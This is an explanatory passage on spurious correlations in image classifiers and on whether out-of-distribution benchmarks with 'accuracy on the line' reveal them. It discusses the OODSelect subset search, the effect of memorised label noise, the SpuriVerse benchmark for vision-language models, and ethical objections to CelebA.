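The earlier example with two cues shows how a line can appear even if networks rely on a background. If the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of training images, a network that follows the attribute is 95% accurate on familiar data, while one that follows the true cue is 85% accurate. If agreement falls to 90% in the shifted data, the first network is still more accurate, at 90% compared with 85%. The order reverses and the reliance on the attribute becomes visible only when agreement drops below 85%.

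Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most natural benchmarks are in the 90% situation. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the central requirement that the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data or become much weaker relative to the noise.

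The paper calls a benchmark that doesn't meet the conditions "misspecified." On such a benchmark, a network can use every correlation in the training data and still do well after the shift. In the paper's audit of widely used datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts, most showed accuracy on the line and only a few passed. The paper suggests natural interventions as a source of better datasets. A pandemic, for example, can change who comes to a hospital and so break associations that used to be stable.

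Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube would miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If the shifted data came from another hospital where just as many of these patients had tubes, the network would do well there too, and the benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line and advise against averaging results over datasets.

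A benchmark's purpose determines whether a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a defect. A benchmark used to forecast accuracy at ordinary new hospitals needs typical shifts, including those that leave the spurious correlation in place.

A line also doesn't prove that the correlation is harmless, because networks differ in general skill as well as in what they rely on. Suppose two networks both follow the attribute on half the images and the true cue on the other half, but the first reads the true cue correctly 75% of the time and the second 95%. When the attribute agrees with the label on 95% of images, they score 85% and 95%. If agreement falls to 10%, they score 42.5% and 52.5%. The second network still scores higher, so the two points lie on a rising line, yet each network has lost 42.5 points by relying on the correlation.

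### Subsets where the line breaks

A shifted dataset may also contain some images on which the line holds and others on which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to look for the second kind:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the familiar data.
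2. Record which shifted images each network classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, then search for the subset of that size on which accuracy is most negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Measure the correlation again with networks that played no part in the search.

The search gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

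| Dataset | Networks trained | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects from four photograph collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
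| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on all the images and −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones, which often showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras.

Several checks suggest that the reversal is more than a chance result of searching through many subsets. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, so small size alone doesn't cause the reversal. Step 4 uses new networks, which rules out a subset that only fits the quirks of particular training runs. A stricter check used networks of different designs, such as ResNets and vision transformers, for the search and the measurement, and the negative correlation on the chest X-rays weakened but remained.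 Searches for different subset sizes also returned many of the same images.

These checks show that the pattern is real, but not that spurious correlations cause it. Label errors could have a similar effect. In a task with two labels, a network that recognises the true class 95% of the time matches the wrong label on 5% of mislabelled images, while a network that recognises it 80% of the time matches the wrong label on 20%. Better networks therefore score worse on these images even without a misleading attribute. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by selecting the images that networks misclassified most often, and found a correlation near zero. That makes label errors a less likely explanation, but the selected images may include hard pictures as well as mislabelled ones. Better networks do better on the hard pictures, which could cancel out the effect of the wrong labels. Hospitals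 may also differ in what they record as a "finding", which would lower the scores of the networks that had best learned the first hospitals' practices.

A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy changes. It can be strongly negative even if better networks lose only a fraction of a point, as long as the loss is consistent. Suppose that for every point gained on familiar data, accuracy rises by 0.5 points on all the X-rays but falls by 0.2 on the selected 77%. Accuracy on the remaining 23% must then rise by 2.8 points. In the aggregate, this large gain on a minority of images would outweigh the small loss on the rest.

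Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond to the view that correlations which hold in aggregate aren't spurious. If an association, such as one between gender and occupation, exists almost everywhere, training and test data will both contain it, and using it will look harmless even though it causes errors for the people who don't fit. The reversed subsets are a reason to look for such people, but they don't show how common the problem is. The preprint claimed that the line "is often" an artefact of aggregation, which the published version weakened to "can be".

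### Noisy labels can reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that, in their experiments, a spurious correlation reversed the usual positive relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy only when the networks also memorised wrong labels.

In one study, researchers trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise until each network fitted every training label. With little noise, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together. With more noise, networks that did better on one did worse on the other. The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on a version of fMoW in which the region of the world was associated with the label. The correlation between the two accuracies was negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and the networks fitted all of them. It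 was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when the networks stopped short of fitting all the noisy labels.

The explanation resembles the one for memorised counterexamples. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant features that happen to distinguish that image. With more training data, the network has more wrong labels to memorise, so it uses more irrelevant features. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and noisy labels, more training data still raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

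Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses m irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift moves these features against the weights by γ on average, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score it gives to any image, the shift changes a positive answer to a negative one with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = m · (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

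With all weights at 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this minimum is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. Each feature has only a small effect, but the effects add up while their random variation partly cancels out.

The clean version of the satellite images contained a deliberately added spurious correlation, but the line still sloped upward, so an upward slope is poor evidence that networks ignore spurious attributes. A downward slope may result as much from memorised label errors as from the correlation. This matters for CelebA, whose annotation errors are common enough for large networks to memorise many of them.

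### What the annotated attributes leave out

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA covers only hair colour and gender, so a network can score well on it but fail on other properties, such as the glasses in the experiment described earlier. Correlations can also combine, so a network with similar accuracy across genders and across age groups might still fail on older women.

Glasses and age are among CelebA's forty annotations, but other cues may have no name. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that networks can detect a patient's race in chest X-rays from features that people have not yet been able to see. They also asked language models to describe what their selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Researchers can't build a label-attribute table for a cue they can't identify, but a search like OODSelect may still find the images on which the cue does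 harm.

### Starting from a model's errors

For models trained on huge collections from the internet, it isn't practical to annotate every possible attribute. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore start from errors and work backwards to the correlations that may have caused them. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images:

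1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. The same model attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation and suggested the misleading feature. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The right answer was the same in all of them.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

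This left 124 cases. In one type, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining. In another, a person walks with ski poles and the model answers "skiing".

On the 124 original images, all 15 tested models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On random questions from the same source benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. This gap is partly due to how the images were selected. The researchers picked images that GPT-4o got wrong, so its score of 15.3% was bound to be low, and other models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes. The generated images are a better test because nobody picked them individually for being misclassified. On those with the misleading feature, the models scored between 23% and 51%, but generated scenes may also be harder to interpret.

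The 30-point filter is lenient too. With ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right 70% of the time on both would show a difference that large by chance in about one case in nine. Since 64% of the cases passed, most of the effects are probably real, but some may be due to chance. A few of the categories also fit the term "spurious correlation" only loosely. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, may just be a failure to tell similar things apart.

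Yang, Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on some of the cases and tested it on about 25 cases with different misleading features. Training on the original images raised accuracy from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the generated ones raised it to 78.4%. They conclude that models can learn a general skill of not being distracted by a dominant association. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%. The obvious answer is nearly always wrong in SpuriVerse, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid obvious answers, which would make it less accurate elsewhere. A written warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original images and lowered it only from 80.5% to 78.6% on ordinary questions.

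SpuriVerse covers correlations found in real errors that no one would have thought to annotate, but experimenters can't control the training data. For example, we don't know how often umbrellas appear with rain in GPT-4o's training data, and we can't vary that frequency to measure its effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues themselves describe datasets with deliberately skewed training sets, such as CelebA and Waterbirds, as particularly useful for testing whether a model learns a correlation from skewed data.

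### Whether to keep using CelebA

Bell and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that CelebA should not be used as a benchmark. The usual task pairs hair colour with a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph, and they believe this reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Their objection is not about measurement, since CelebA has the highest K in their study and does well on all three of their tests.

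The annotation also limits what a result can show, because "blond men" are people whom annotators perceived as blond and male. These labels are adequate for testing whether a network uses visible features that correlate with the annotation, but they don't support claims about how well a classifier works for men, women or non-binary people as they describe themselves.

The argument for keeping CelebA is that few other collections allow the same control. Experimenters can use its annotations to vary how often each label occurs with each attribute, and can compare their results with years of earlier work. Much of this doesn't require the gender annotation. Smiling can be the label and an open mouth the attribute, or a watermark can replace gender as the misleading cue. Studies that only test how a method handles a correlation of known strength can avoid pictures of people by using Waterbirds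 or Citybirds. Gender is harder to replace in research on whether face classifiers treat people differently, but a dataset in which people state their own gender would be a better choice for that work.
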